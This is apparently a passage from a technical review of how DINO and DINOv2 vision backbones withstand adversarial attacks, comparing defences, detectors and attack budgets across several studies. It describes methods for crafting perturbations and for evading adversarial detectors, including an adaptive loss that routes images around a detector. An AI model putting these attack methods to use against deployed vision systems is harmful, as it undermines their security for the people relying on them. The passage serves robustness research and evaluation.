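| FGSM, 0.26/255 | 90.3% | 93.2% | 91.9% | 91.9% | 93.3% | 89.7% | 90.3% |
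| FGSM, 7.7/255 | 1.5% | 13.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% | 26.6% | 84.3% | 72.1% |
| FGSM, 25.5/255 | 3.1% | 12.3% | 76.1% | 75.4% | 20.6% | 70.7% | 66.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, no fixed budget | 0.1% | 55.4% | 86.6% | 80.0% | 71.0% | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Transfer, PGD, 7.7/255 | 7.7% | 13.7% | 66.0% | 51.6% | 25.6% | 43.3% | 18.1% |
| Mean over the eight attacks | 24.0% | 35.2% | 87.3% | 83.1% | 41.5% | 72.6% | 62.4% |

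The study's main result is that ensemble adversarial training raised average accuracy under attack from 24.0% to 87.3%, while clean accuracy fell by four points. Both averages give equal weight to seven attacks on the undefended target and the one transfer attack. Without the transfer attack, they would be 26.3% and 90.3%. The two attacks at 0.26/255 account for 22.4 of the 24.0 points in the undefended average, because the classifier resisted them fairly well even without a defence.

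### Better than clean

An average over attacks is a poor measure of security because an attacker can choose the one that works best. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends taking the most successful attack for each image and then averaging over images. The table doesn't contain results for individual images, but it does set an upper limit on robust accuracy. The head from ensemble training at 7.7/255 scored 66.0% under the transfer attack, which used the same budget, so its robust accuracy at 7.7/255 is at most 66.0%, even though it scored 98.7% under PGD computed on the undefended target.

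The 98.7% accuracy under PGD is odd, because the same head scored only 93.3% on clean images. The strongest possible attack can never raise accuracy above the clean score, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged, but PGD had made these images easier to classify.

The defence also reversed which attack did more damage. Without it, PGD at 25.5/255 did slightly more damage than FGSM. With the same ensemble-trained head, accuracy was 97.5% under PGD and 76.1% under FGSM, which is normally the weaker attack. The most likely explanation is that the head, having trained on PGD images, had learned the pattern that PGD leaves in the features and was less accurate on the slightly different pattern that FGSM leaves.

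The clearest sign of this is the adversarial head trained at 7.7/255, which correctly classified almost all images attacked at that budget but almost no clean ones. A head that relied on the animals' appearance should not fail on unaltered photographs of them. A head that fails on clean images is useful only if the detector almost never makes a mistake, and the detector was reliable only for attacks like those in its training data.

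| Detector's training attack | PGD, 0.26/255 | PGD, 7.7/255 | PGD, 25.5/255 | FGSM, 7.7/255 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.26/255 | 58.2% | 73.4% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 72.5% |
| PGD, 7.7/255 | 50.2% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 56.5% |
| PGD, 25.5/255 | 50.0% | 81.4% | 99.9% | 96.3% | 50.3% |

These figures are the share of all images, clean and attacked, that the detector labelled correctly. The detector trained at 7.7/255 scored 99.5% on attacks of that strength but 50.2%, which is chance level, on attacks at 0.26/255. If half the test images were clean, the 99.5% score means that it raised a false alarm on at most 1% of them, so it caught at most about 1.4% of the attacks at 0.26/255. Missing these attacks did little harm because the original head classifies most of them correctly.

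Missing a Carlini-Wagner attack was far more serious. This attack keeps its changes as small as possible, so its images tend to lie just beyond the decision boundary of the head it targets, with features close to clean ones. Most of them passed the detector trained at 7.7/255 and reached the original head, which they had been built to fool. Accuracy fell to 5.7%, even though the attack used no information about the defence.

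Ensemble training did much better here, at 86.6%, but probably just because it replaces the original head, which moves the decision boundary. Images that were barely on the wrong side of the old boundary can easily fall on the right side of the new one. An attacker who ran the Carlini-Wagner search against the new head would look for the new boundary instead.

Training the detector at 0.26/255 improved the result against Carlini-Wagner to 71.0%, but this detector also flagged many clean images. Pairing it with the adversarial head trained at 7.7/255 reduced clean accuracy to 51.8%. With a head trained at 0.26/255, clean accuracy stayed at 96.9% because that head also works on clean images, but this combination scored only 1.1% under PGD at 7.7/255.

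### Attacking the defended classifier

None of these tests used attacks adapted to the defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares a final adaptive attack, built once the defence is complete, to held-out test data. A defender who tunes a system against known attacks and then reports results on the same attacks has shown only that the tuning worked. Tramèr and colleagues describe attacks that are not adapted to the defence as a useful sanity check, and advise researchers to put them in an appendix. Rando and colleagues listed adaptive attacks as future work.

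An adaptive attacker can run ordinary white-box PGD through the ensemble-trained head, because the defended classifier is still a backbone followed by a head. In the study's adversarial training experiment, the head trained on PGD attacks generated against it as it changed, and its accuracy still collapsed at larger budgets. A head trained only on attacks against a fixed surrogate is unlikely to do better.

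The detector system contains a switch between two heads, which interrupts the gradient, but an attacker can treat each side of the switch separately. Let $d(\phi(x'))$ be the detector's score, positive when it flags the image, and let $L_c$ and $L_a$ be the losses of the original and adversarial heads. The attacker looks for a change within the budget that increases one of

$$L_c(x', y) - \lambda \max(0, d(\phi(x'))) \qquad \text{or} \qquad L_a(x', y) - \lambda \max(0, -d(\phi(x')))$$

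where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the detector. The expression on the left rewards an error by the original head and penalises detection. The one on the right does the opposite: it encourages the detector to raise an alarm, so that the image goes to the adversarial head. That route may be easy, since the adversarial head is wrong on almost all clean images, and an attacker would mainly need to trigger a false alarm. The defence has given the attacker a second way in.

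Keeping the head and detector secret would not necessarily help. An attacker needs only the backbone, which is public for DINO, to match an image's features to those of a clean image from another class, as in the VGG experiment. If the match is close enough, the detector has nothing unusual to flag and the original head gives the wrong class. The Zurich experiments did not test how closely an attacker can match DINO features within 7.7/255.

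### The record of broken detectors

Detectors have a poor record against informed attackers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors against attackers who knew nothing about the detector, knew how it was trained, or also had its weights. With full knowledge of the detector, they evaded all ten. Their usual method was to combine the classifier and detector into one function with an extra "adversarial" class, which scores highest whenever the detector flags the input. They then ran their standard attack on this function, targeting one of the real classes.

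Two of the ten detectors closely resemble the DINO detector. The first, a separate network trained to tell clean images from attacked ones, caught 98% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on handwritten digits when they weren't designed to evade it. When they were, every attack succeeded, and the average change to the image grew only from 2.05 to 2.31 in Euclidean length. The second used the inner features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and detected simple attacks such as FGSM with 99% probability. Carlini and Wagner fooled both the classifier and this detector with changes that were 34% larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone, but still invisible.

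The study also tested an attacker who did not have the detector's weights and instead trained a similar detector on different data. On digits, attacks against this copy also fooled the original 84% of the time, or 98% with somewhat larger changes to the images. Anyone who knows how a DINO user built a detector could train a similar copy on the public backbone and use it to craft attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues examined a statistical test that flags images whose class scores change unusually under random noise. Its reported detection rate was 71.4% for attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Their new white-box attack, with the same budget, gave each image class scores that resembled those of a clean image from another class and stayed stable under noise. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the test detected none of the images.

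Combining several models has not solved the problem either. Rando and colleagues cited an earlier defence by Abbasi and Gagné, which combines a general classifier with specialists trained on groups of easily confused classes. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked all of these classifiers together by adding up their losses. With white-box access and no fixed limit on the size of the change, they fooled the defence on every digit image they tried, although the average change had to be 81% larger than for a single classifier. In the Zurich system, the detector and both heads share one backbone, so an attacker has less diversity to overcome.

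*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that detection is much easier than robust classification. Suppose a system classifies clean images correctly and, for any change up to $\epsilon$, either gives the right answer or rejects the image. It can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes up to $\epsilon/2$ without rejecting anything. Given a rejected image, the new classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of it for an image that the system accepts, and uses that image's label. If the rejected image was changed by at most $\epsilon/2$, the search must succeed, because the clean original is within that distance. Any accepted image it finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from the original, so its label is correct.

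The search is far too slow to use in practice, but the argument helps check whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr applied it to fourteen published detectors and found that the claims for twelve of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. If the DINO detector's 99.5% accuracy held for every possible attack at 7.7/255, it would imply a classifier with well over 90% robust accuracy at about 3.8/255. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 without extra training data was then about 79%. The nine-class task is different, so the comparison is rough, but such a result would be surprising from a linear layer on a frozen backbone.

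Some detectors have partly withstood adaptive attacks. The most successful of the ten from 2017 switched off random parts of the classifier and measured how much its predictions varied. The first adaptive attack on it failed, with 60% of the images still detected. An attack with a better loss function succeeded 98% of the time, but on CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times larger than without the defence. Another partly successful defence used adversarially trained detectors, one for each CIFAR-10 class. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 55% for a classifier built from these detectors. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 37% with a white-box attack at 8/255, and much longer attacks lowered it by only about one more point. Adversarial training of an ordinary classifier achieves higher robust accuracy than this.

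## The 2025 comparison of DINO with other label-free and supervised models

The Zurich experiments could not show whether DINO's lead at the smallest budget came from training without labels, because the two networks may have differed in training data and heads. Three researchers at Koç University in Turkey ran a larger and better controlled comparison of seven label-free training methods and one supervised model. They presented it at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025 as *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self Supervised Learning in Vision*. They concluded that label-free models are generally more robust than supervised ones in image classification, but that the advantage is smaller in segmentation and object detection.

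DINO's results don't fit this conclusion well. On the type of network used in most of the tests, DINO averaged 34.2% accuracy under attack, and the supervised model averaged 34.5%. A vision transformer trained with DINO averaged 45.2%, but the study included no supervised vision transformer to compare it with.

### Eight networks and 34 attacks

The main comparison uses eight ResNet-50 convolutional networks, because most label-free methods have no publicly available vision transformer. DINO can train both kinds of network. Each network has 23.5 million parameters and was trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images, but only the supervised one used the labels.

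The label-free methods differ in how they avoid collapse. BYOL, like DINO, trains a student to match a slowly updated teacher. SimCLR and MoCo v3 are contrastive methods, which pull together the features of two views of one image and push apart those of different images. SwAV sorts images into clusters, while Barlow Twins and VICReg keep features from becoming correlated with one another.

For classification, the researchers ran 18 attacks that compute a separate change for each image and 16 that compute one change for all images. *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) describes each attack and gives its results. It lists the main budgets for FGSM and PGD as 0.25 and 1 without a unit, but they are almost certainly in 255ths. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 would let the attacker replace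 any image with any other, and 0.25 would be about 64/255, at which PGD should reduce accuracy to almost zero. Instead, PGD at 0.25 left the DINO ViT-B with 57.9% accuracy, very close to the 56.8% that Rando and colleagues measured at 0.26/255.

### One change for every image

A universal perturbation is a single pattern $\delta$ that an attacker computes once and then adds to every image. For a classifier $f$, the attacker looks for the pattern that changes as many predictions as possible within the budget:

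$$\max_{\delta} \; P_x\big[f(x+\delta) \ne f(x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

Attacking many images with the same pattern is harder than attacking one image, because the pattern has to work on subjects as different as a dog and a lorry. Once the attacker has the pattern, however, applying it to a new image takes no further computation, and the attacker doesn't need to see the image in advance. A successful pattern also points to a weakness of the model as a whole, since it isn't tailored to any one image.

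The original method goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern does not yet fool the model on an image, the method finds the smallest extra change that would move the image across the decision boundary, adds it to the pattern and clips the result to stay within the budget. Later methods don't need labels. SSP looks for a pattern that distorts the network's internal features as much as possible, and L4A targets the lowest layers, which change least during fine-tuning. Other methods don't need images either. FFF, for example, looks for a pattern that drives the activations in many layers to extreme values.

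The supplement does not list budgets for the universal perturbations, so their results can be used to compare models within the study but cannot be compared with results from other studies.

### DINO and the supervised ResNet

The table shows ImageNet accuracy for the models most relevant to DINO. The two PGD columns show accuracy under white-box attacks with 20 steps, and the last three columns show averages over the attacks. The universal averages for DINOv2 are recalculated from the individual results, because the printed ones appear to be the sum of 16 scores divided by 17.

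| Model | Clean | PGD, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 | Mean, 18 per-image attacks | Mean, 16 universal attacks | Mean, all 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 35.3% | 0.4% | 31.4% | 38.0% | 34.5% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 25.7% | 0.2% | 27.3% | 41.9% | 34.2% |
| MoCo v3 ResNet-50 | 74.6% | 42.4% | 1.1% | 34.0% | 47.8% | 40.5% |
| DINO ViT-S | 77.0% | 51.0% | 0.0% | 37.8% | 46.1% | 41.7% |
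| DINO ViT-B | 78.0% | 57.9% | 8.6% | 42.6% | 48.1% | 45.2% |
| MoCo v3 ViT-S | 73.2% | 33.4% | 0.0% | 30.4% | 26.3% | 28.5% |
| MoCo v3 ViT-B | 76.7% | 45.1% | 1.1% | 35.5% | 40.3% | 37.7% |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 81.3% | 38.8% | 0.3% | 35.6% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 84.4% | 48.5% | 0.8% | 40.5% | 48.5% | 44.2% |

The DINO and supervised ResNets nearly tie overall, but DINO is 4.1 points worse under per-image attacks and 3.9 points better under universal ones. Its advantage under universal attacks comes entirely from SSP and the three versions of L4A, all of which attack internal features without using labels. SSP, for example, left DINO with 38.6% accuracy and the supervised model with 9.4%. Under the other twelve universal attacks, DINO averages 3.2 points lower than the supervised model.

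These averages are not robust accuracies. They weight all attacks equally, including one that changes a single pixel, which left the DINO ResNet at 72.8% accuracy, and two with no fixed budget, which reduced its accuracy to zero. Under PGD at 1/255, none of the eight ResNets kept more than 1.5% accuracy.

Across all 34 attacks, four of the seven label-free ResNets (MoCo v3, BYOL, VICReg and Barlow Twins) beat the supervised one, while DINO, SwAV and SimCLR did not. The count of four is uncertain because the results for Barlow Twins and VICReg agree to within 0.05 points on 16 of the 18 per-image attacks. Two networks trained separately with different losses would be unlikely to match so closely. One possible explanation is that the same weights were accidentally tested twice.

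The choice of label-free method also matters more than whether the training used labels. Three successive versions of MoCo on a ResNet-50 averaged 17.4%, 32.4% and 40.5%, a range of 23 points, while the best label-free ResNet beat the supervised one by only 6 points. Removing colour distortions from BYOL's training augmentations lowered its average from 38.9% to 28.4%, although its clean accuracy also fell by about 11 points. The supervised baseline is a standard network from the PyTorch library, so its training recipe differs from the label-free ones in more than the use of labels. Because changes to the recipe can have such large effects, the 6-point advantage is weak evidence for a general benefit of label-free training.

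### The transformer results

Moving from a ResNet-50 to a ViT-S raised DINO's average from 34.2% to 41.7%, although the two networks are similar in size. The ViT-B reached 45.2% with about four times as many parameters. Some of the universal attacks may have worked badly on ViTs because they were designed for convolutional networks and the Koç group had to adapt them. All three versions of FFF left the DINO ViT-B within 0.6 points of its clean accuracy. ASV, another universal attack, reduced every transformer to exactly 0.10%, which is chance level, but left the DINO ResNet at 68.7%. Leaving out these four attacks reduces the ViT-B's advantage over the DINO ResNet under universal attacks from 6.3 to 4.4 points. Its advantage under per-image attacks is larger and does not depend on these four.

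These results don't show that training without labels made the DINO transformers robust. The only fully supervised model in the ImageNet tests is the ResNet-50, which differs from the DINO ViT-B in architecture, size and training method. MoCo v3 is also label-free, but it was less robust with a ViT than with a ResNet-50, and its ViT-B averaged 7.5 points less than the DINO ViT-B. Combining a ViT with label-free training therefore does not alone explain the DINO transformers' robustness.

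The closest substitute for a supervised transformer is the MAE ViT-B, which its developers trained without labels to reconstruct hidden patches and then fine-tuned with labels. It averaged 43.9% over the 34 attacks, slightly less than the DINO ViT-B. Results on individual attacks were mixed, so this comparison does not settle the question either. Under PGD at 0.25/255, MAE kept 45.1% and DINO 57.9%, but under FGSM at 1/255, MAE kept 41.6% and DINO 22.2%.

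DINOv2 is more accurate than DINO on clean images but lost more accuracy under the smallest PGD attack. Accuracy fell by 36 points for the DINOv2 ViT-B and by 20 for the DINO ViT-B. At ViT-S size, the drops were 42 and 26 points. DINOv2's much larger training set and different loss functions therefore did not make it more resistant to this attack. Which change caused the larger drops is hard to tell, because these DINOv2 models were also distilled from a larger one and use smaller patches.

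The PGD results for the DINO ViT-S at 1/255 need caution, because the model had 0.0% accuracy under the 20-step attack but 3.8% under the 40-step attack, and a longer attack should not be weaker. Its accuracy at this budget is close to zero in either case.

### Why the 2022 and 2025 conclusions differ

In 2022, Rando and colleagues found no significant difference in robustness between DINO and supervised models, while the Koç researchers found in 2025 that label-free models were more robust. Different attack budgets explain much of this disagreement. The 2022 conclusion rests mainly on PGD at 7.7/255, which left almost nothing to compare. The 2025 FGSM and PGD budgets are 8 to 32 times smaller than the usual 8/255.

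Together, the two studies suggest that the DINO ViT-B's accuracy under white-box PGD falls from about 57% at a perturbation of about 0.25/255 to about 8% at 1/255 and 0% at nearly 8/255. Any advantage from the training method must therefore show up mostly below 1/255. In the 2022 data, DINO was 9.1 points ahead of a supervised ViT-B/16 at 0.26/255, but in the 2025 data, the DINO ResNet was 9.6 points behind the supervised ResNet at 0.25/255. The direction of the difference depends on the architecture, or on differences in training that neither study controlled for.

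Such an advantage also has limited practical value, because rounding removes a quarter-step attack and a change of one full step defeats nearly all of these models.

### New tasks with a frozen backbone

The Koç group next trained linear heads for nine other image-recognition datasets, keeping the ResNet-50 backbones frozen. Averaged over the datasets and all 34 attacks, DINO's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 35.6%, and the supervised model's fell from 74.6% to 31.2%. Much of DINO's 4.4-point lead under attack comes from its higher clean accuracy, since both models lost more than half of their clean accuracy.

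The lead also varies by dataset. Under white-box PGD at 0.25/255, DINO kept 55.6% on flower photographs, compared with 37.0% for the supervised model. On the thumbnail photographs of CIFAR-10, the supervised model led with 36.9% to DINO's 22.3%. The overall average is therefore little help in choosing a backbone for a particular task.

Robustness on ImageNet still predicted robustness on the new tasks fairly well, with a correlation of 0.94 between the relative losses in accuracy across the eight models. The researchers suggest using ImageNet tests as a guide to how a backbone will behave under a new linear head. With only eight models, the correlation is a rough estimate, and it describes average behaviour over many datasets.

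### Head, backbone and fine-tuning

To find out whether the head or the backbone was responsible for the errors, the researchers measured how far an attack moves the features $f$ and the logits $l$. They defined two ratios:

$$D = \frac{\text{mean}\big(1-\cos(l, l_{adv})\big)}{\text{mean}\big(1-\cos(f, f_{adv})\big)}, \qquad M = \frac{\text{mean}\,\|l-l_{adv}\|_2}{\text{mean}\,\|f-f_{adv}\|_2}$$

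The direction ratio $D$ compares how much the logit and feature vectors turn, and the magnitude ratio $M$ compares how far they move. A high $D$ means the attack turns the logits more than the features. With a linear head, a shift $\Delta f$ in the features shifts the logits by $W\Delta f$, so a small shift in the features can have a large effect on the logits if it lies in a direction that the head weights heavily.

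The table gives these ratios for white-box FGSM at 0.25/255, both with a frozen backbone and after fine-tuning.

| ResNet-50 | Task | Clean | FGSM, 0.25/255 | $D$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | ImageNet | 75.3% | 24.7% | 1.2 | 14.1 |
| Supervised | ImageNet | 76.1% | 38.8% | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| DINO | CIFAR-10, frozen backbone | 93.9% | 27.6% | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Supervised | CIFAR-10, frozen backbone | 91.4% | 42.8% | 1.8 | 0.7 |
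| DINO | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 96.9% | 77.8% | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Supervised | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 96.2% | 62.3% | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The researchers attribute much of the vulnerability of frozen models to the head, although in one caption they describe a high $D$ as a sign that the backbone dominates. Their main evidence is that a regression on the two ratios predicts the loss of accuracy well for frozen backbones ($R^2$ of 0.56 to 0.85) and less well after fine-tuning (0.05 to 0.52). These values are less informative than they look, because a regression with two predictors and eight data points has an expected $R^2$ of about 0.29 even if the predictors are unrelated to the outcome. The lowest value for frozen backbones (0.56, on ImageNet) is also almost the same as the highest after fine-tuning (0.52, on CIFAR-10).

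Both ratios have limits. Multiplying all the features by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but makes $M$ ten times smaller, so differences in $M$ between models may reflect only the scale of their features. On ImageNet, $D$ is slightly lower for DINO than for the supervised model, even though DINO lost far more accuracy. Neither ratio can show that the head alone is at fault, because the logits change only if the backbone's features change.

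FGSM is also a poor basis for this analysis. On CIFAR-10 with a frozen backbone, DINO's accuracy under FGSM rose from 27.6% at 0.25/255 to 52.6% at 1/255, while PGD at 1/255 reduced it to zero. The choice of attack also affects comparisons between models at 0.25/255. The paper contrasts SwAV, which has a high $D$ and kept 19.4% accuracy under FGSM, with SimCLR, which has a low $D$ and kept 37.9%. Under PGD at the same budget, they kept 21.0% and 23.5%. The researchers warn that their findings about the ratios may not hold for iterative attacks.

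Fine-tuning does seem to change robustness, however the ratios are interpreted. On CIFAR-10, DINO went from 15 points behind the supervised model to 15 points ahead. On CIFAR-100, DINO stayed behind, but its accuracy under the same attack rose from 16.0% to 52.9%. Across all per-image attacks and models, the average relative loss of accuracy fell from 60% with a frozen backbone to 49% after fine-tuning, so the effect is not limited to FGSM.

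A likely reason is that a linear head cannot change the features it gets, so it gives weight to any feature that helps on clean images, even one that an attacker can easily move. Fine-tuning can change the features. This fits the finding that a model's weakness to per-image attacks on ImageNet correlated only weakly (0.36) with its weakness after fine-tuning. For universal perturbations the correlation remained 0.93, and the average loss fell only from 49% to 43%. Fine-tuning apparently leaves more of the weaknesses that universal perturbations exploit.

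### Segmentation and detection

The advantage of label-free training nearly disappeared in segmentation, where a model labels every region of an image. The researchers put a segmentation network called DeepLabV3+ on the frozen ResNet backbones and ran seven attacks. They measured the overlap between predicted and correct regions on a scale from 0 to 100. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, DINO fell from 77.0 to 18.8 under attack and the supervised model from 74.2 to 16.5. All eight models lost between 73% and 78% of their original scores. On street scenes from Cityscapes, DINO scored 16.2 under attack and the supervised model 16.1.

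The researchers took the uniform collapse as a sign that the attacks mainly exploit the segmentation network rather than the backbone. The attacks may instead have been too strong, or too weak, to reveal differences between the models. On Pascal VOC, two attacks reduced every model to a score below 1, while another left DINO at 75.3, close to its clean score. Like the Carlini-Wagner attack, some of the seven have no fixed limit on how much they can change an image, so low scores under them are expected. Each attack also computed its gradient through the whole system, so it could exploit weaknesses in both the backbone and the segmentation network.

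Results for object detectors were less uniform. On COCO photographs, again with frozen backbones, the average detection score under attack was 16.3 for DINO and 12.3 for the supervised model, compared with clean scores of 38.6 and 37.0. On INRIA Person, a person-detection dataset, the corresponding scores under attack were 22.0 and 18.0. The choice of attack affected the scores much more than the choice of backbone did. The DINO detector on INRIA Person scored 79.7 under PGD but 1.0 under the strongest attack. All these tests used ResNets, so they do not show how a DINO transformer's patch tokens behave under attack.

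### Predictive but fragile features

A theory from 2019 gives one reason to expect label-free models to be more robust. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that attacks exploit real patterns in the data that help to predict the label but that tiny changes can reverse. Take a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and let a feature $f(x)$ be any number computed from the image. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst change within the budget:

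$$\mathbb{E}[y\, f(x)] > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A fragile feature, such as a faint texture slightly more common in photographs of cats, meets the first condition but not the second. Supervised training rewards the network for using such features because they improve accuracy on clean images. To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a classifier mistook them for another class, then trained a new classifier on the altered images with those wrong labels. The new classifier still did much better than chance on ordinary photographs, so the tiny changes must have contained information useful for real images.

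Models trained without labels may be less likely to learn these patterns because they aren't trained to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues tested a related idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). According to the summary in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self Supervised Learning in Vision*, they found that fragile features were less useful for contrastive learning, models that reconstruct masked images and image-generating diffusion models than for supervised learning. This suggests that such features are partly specific to supervised training.

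DINO could still be easy to attack. It belongs to none of those three families, and a white-box attacker can compute a gradient through DINO to find whatever fragile features it has, without relying on those of a supervised model. DINO's training loss could well reward fragile features, since any pattern that stays the same across random crops of an image helps the student match the teacher, even if a tiny adversarial change would destroy that pattern. The DINO ResNet's low score under per-image attacks is consistent with this.

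Evidence on contrastive learning is also divided. Mehlman and Narayanan (2025), in *Adversarial robustness of self supervised learning features*, found that contrastive features resisted attacks better than supervised ones. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) had found the opposite, which they attributed to contrastive training spreading features evenly over a sphere. They expected non-contrastive methods such as DINO to do better. In the Koç experiments on ResNets, the contrastive MoCo v3 was the most robust under per-image attacks, while DINO lost the largest share of its accuracy. Neither the absence of labels nor the type of label-free loss seems to predict robustness reliably.

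### Hard photographs and ordinary corruptions

Much of the literature on DINO uses "robustness" to mean accuracy on naturally difficult or corrupted images, rather than resistance to adversarial attacks. Siméoni and colleagues tested DINOv3 on two common benchmarks of this kind, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. Although the "A" stands for "adversarial", ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. ImageNet-C adds ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and compression.

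Good scores on these sets matter to a user whose camera is out of focus or whose subject is in an unusual position. They do not show that a model resists attacks, because neither set includes a search for the change that would most harm the tested model. A model can handle noise well and still fail under PGD at 1/255. Çağatan and colleagues attacked DINO and DINOv2 but not DINOv3, the newest generation, so their study does not show whether it resists such attacks better.

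## Attacks on DINOv2 features without knowledge of the task

Most of the attacks in the Zurich and Koç experiments used a particular head. Keeping the head private may not stop an attacker, because the backbone is public and any head that receives badly altered features is likely to give a wrong answer. The same altered photograph could fool one company's classifier and another's image search.

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, measured how much an attacker gains from knowing only the target's backbone. They trained 352 classifiers on 21 public backbones, including two first-generation DINO transformers. Attacks computed on the bare backbone worked better than almost all attacks computed on substitute classifiers built from the same backbone, and nearly as well as white-box attacks. The bare-backbone attacks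 also beat a black-box attack, but that attack was limited to ten queries per image, and according to the paper such attacks usually need 1,000 to 100,000. The main results are averages over backbones, so they don't show how well the attacks worked on the DINO models.

### Measuring damage to the features

A feature attack needs a measure of how far the features have moved. As before, $\phi(x)$ stands for the backbone's features of an image $x$. Kowalczuk and colleagues maximised the Euclidean distance between attacked and clean features:

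$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2$$

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, instead minimised the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \frac{(\phi(x+\delta)-\mu)\cdot(\phi(x)-\mu)}{\|\phi(x+\delta)-\mu\|_2\,\|\phi(x)-\mu\|_2}$$

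Here $\mu$ is the average feature vector over a set of ordinary images. A similarity of 1 means that the attack has not changed the features' direction, 0 means that the attacked features are at right angles to the clean ones, and −1 means that they point the opposite way.

The two objectives can favour different changes. Doubling the length of a feature vector moves it a long way in Euclidean distance but does not change its direction. A linear head would often give the same answer, because doubling $z$ doubles every entry of $Wz$ and leaves their order unchanged. The Euclidean attack can therefore use part of its perturbation budget on a change that does little to alter the prediction.

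Subtracting $\mu$ matters because the features of all images may share a large part. Suppose this part has length 3, and each image adds its own part of length 1 at right angles to it. Two unrelated images, whose own parts are also at right angles to each other, then have a cosine similarity of 9/10 before centring and 0 after it. Arakelyan and colleagues used the cosine without centring. In the tests by Pulfer and colleagues, centring helped the attack only slightly. On Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, it lowered the accuracy of an attacked DINO ViT-B from 5.6% to 5.4% and that of a DINOv2 ViT-B from 0.4% to 0.2%. These attacks had a budget of 8/255 and did not use the head.

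An attacker must also choose which outputs to include in $\phi$. Kowalczuk and colleagues attacked the class token when the task was classification, and the patch tokens when it was segmentation or depth estimation. Their attacker therefore needed to know the kind of task, but not the head. An attacker who doesn't know the task has to pick one set of tokens without knowing whether it will work.

### The 2025 task-agnostic study

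Pulfer and colleagues tested this choice on DINOv2 in a study of 18 transformers trained with DINO, DINOv2 and five other label-free methods. They let no pixel value change by more than 8/255 and aimed for a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels. Higher ratios mean less average distortion, and 40 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 2.55/255. Changing every pixel value by the full 8/255 would give about 30 decibels, so the 40-decibel target is much stricter than the 8/255 limit alone. They rounded the attacked images and saved them as ordinary files before testing them, so the results do not depend on unrounded pixel values.

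The table shows results on Pascal VOC photographs for two DINOv2 models with frozen backbones. Classification scores are accuracies, and segmentation scores are overlaps from 0 to 100. The three feature attacks use only the backbone, while the two task attacks also use the weights of one head.

| Attack | ViT-S, classification | ViT-S, segmentation | ViT-B, classification | ViT-B, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
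| None | 96.3% | 81.4 | 97.0% | 80.8 |
| Features: class token | 7.9% | 19.2 | 11.8% | 23.5 |
| Features: patch tokens | 0.1% | 11.6 | 0.0% | 7.5 |
| Features: both | 2.0% | 13.3 | 2.1% | 11.8 |
| Task: classification | 0.0% | 19.8 | 0.0% | 14.1 |
| Task: segmentation | 40.6% | 9.2 | 43.9% | 8.9 |

Attacking the patch tokens is the best choice for an attacker who does not know the task. This attack did about as much damage to each task as the attack built for that task. Ordinary image processing affected the same ViT-S far less. Heavy JPEG compression lowered its classification accuracy by half a point, and strong blur lowered it by less than two points.

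Surprisingly, attacking the patch tokens also hurt classification more than attacking the class token did. In a further test on the ViT-S, the class-token attack lowered the class token's similarity with its clean value to −0.8, which is almost the opposite direction, yet the classifier still got 7.5% of images right. The patch-token attack lowered the similarity only to −0.3, but accuracy fell to 0.1%. The classification head may have used the patch tokens as well, as some DINOv2 heads do. Alternatively, the change in angle may be a poor predictor of lost accuracy, because a head weights some directions in feature space more heavily than others.

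The choice of layer also made a large difference. All the attacks in the table targeted the last layer, whose output the heads receive. When the researchers instead attacked the patch tokens of the fifth layer, classification accuracy stayed at 72.6%. Attacks on the first layer did more damage, and the researchers had no explanation for why attacking the middle layers worked so poorly.

Pulfer and colleagues argue that attacks designed for one task transfer poorly to others. Their results support this only for the segmentation attack, which left classification accuracy above 40%. The classification attack lowered the segmentation score about as much as the class-token attack did on the ViT-S, and more on the ViT-B.

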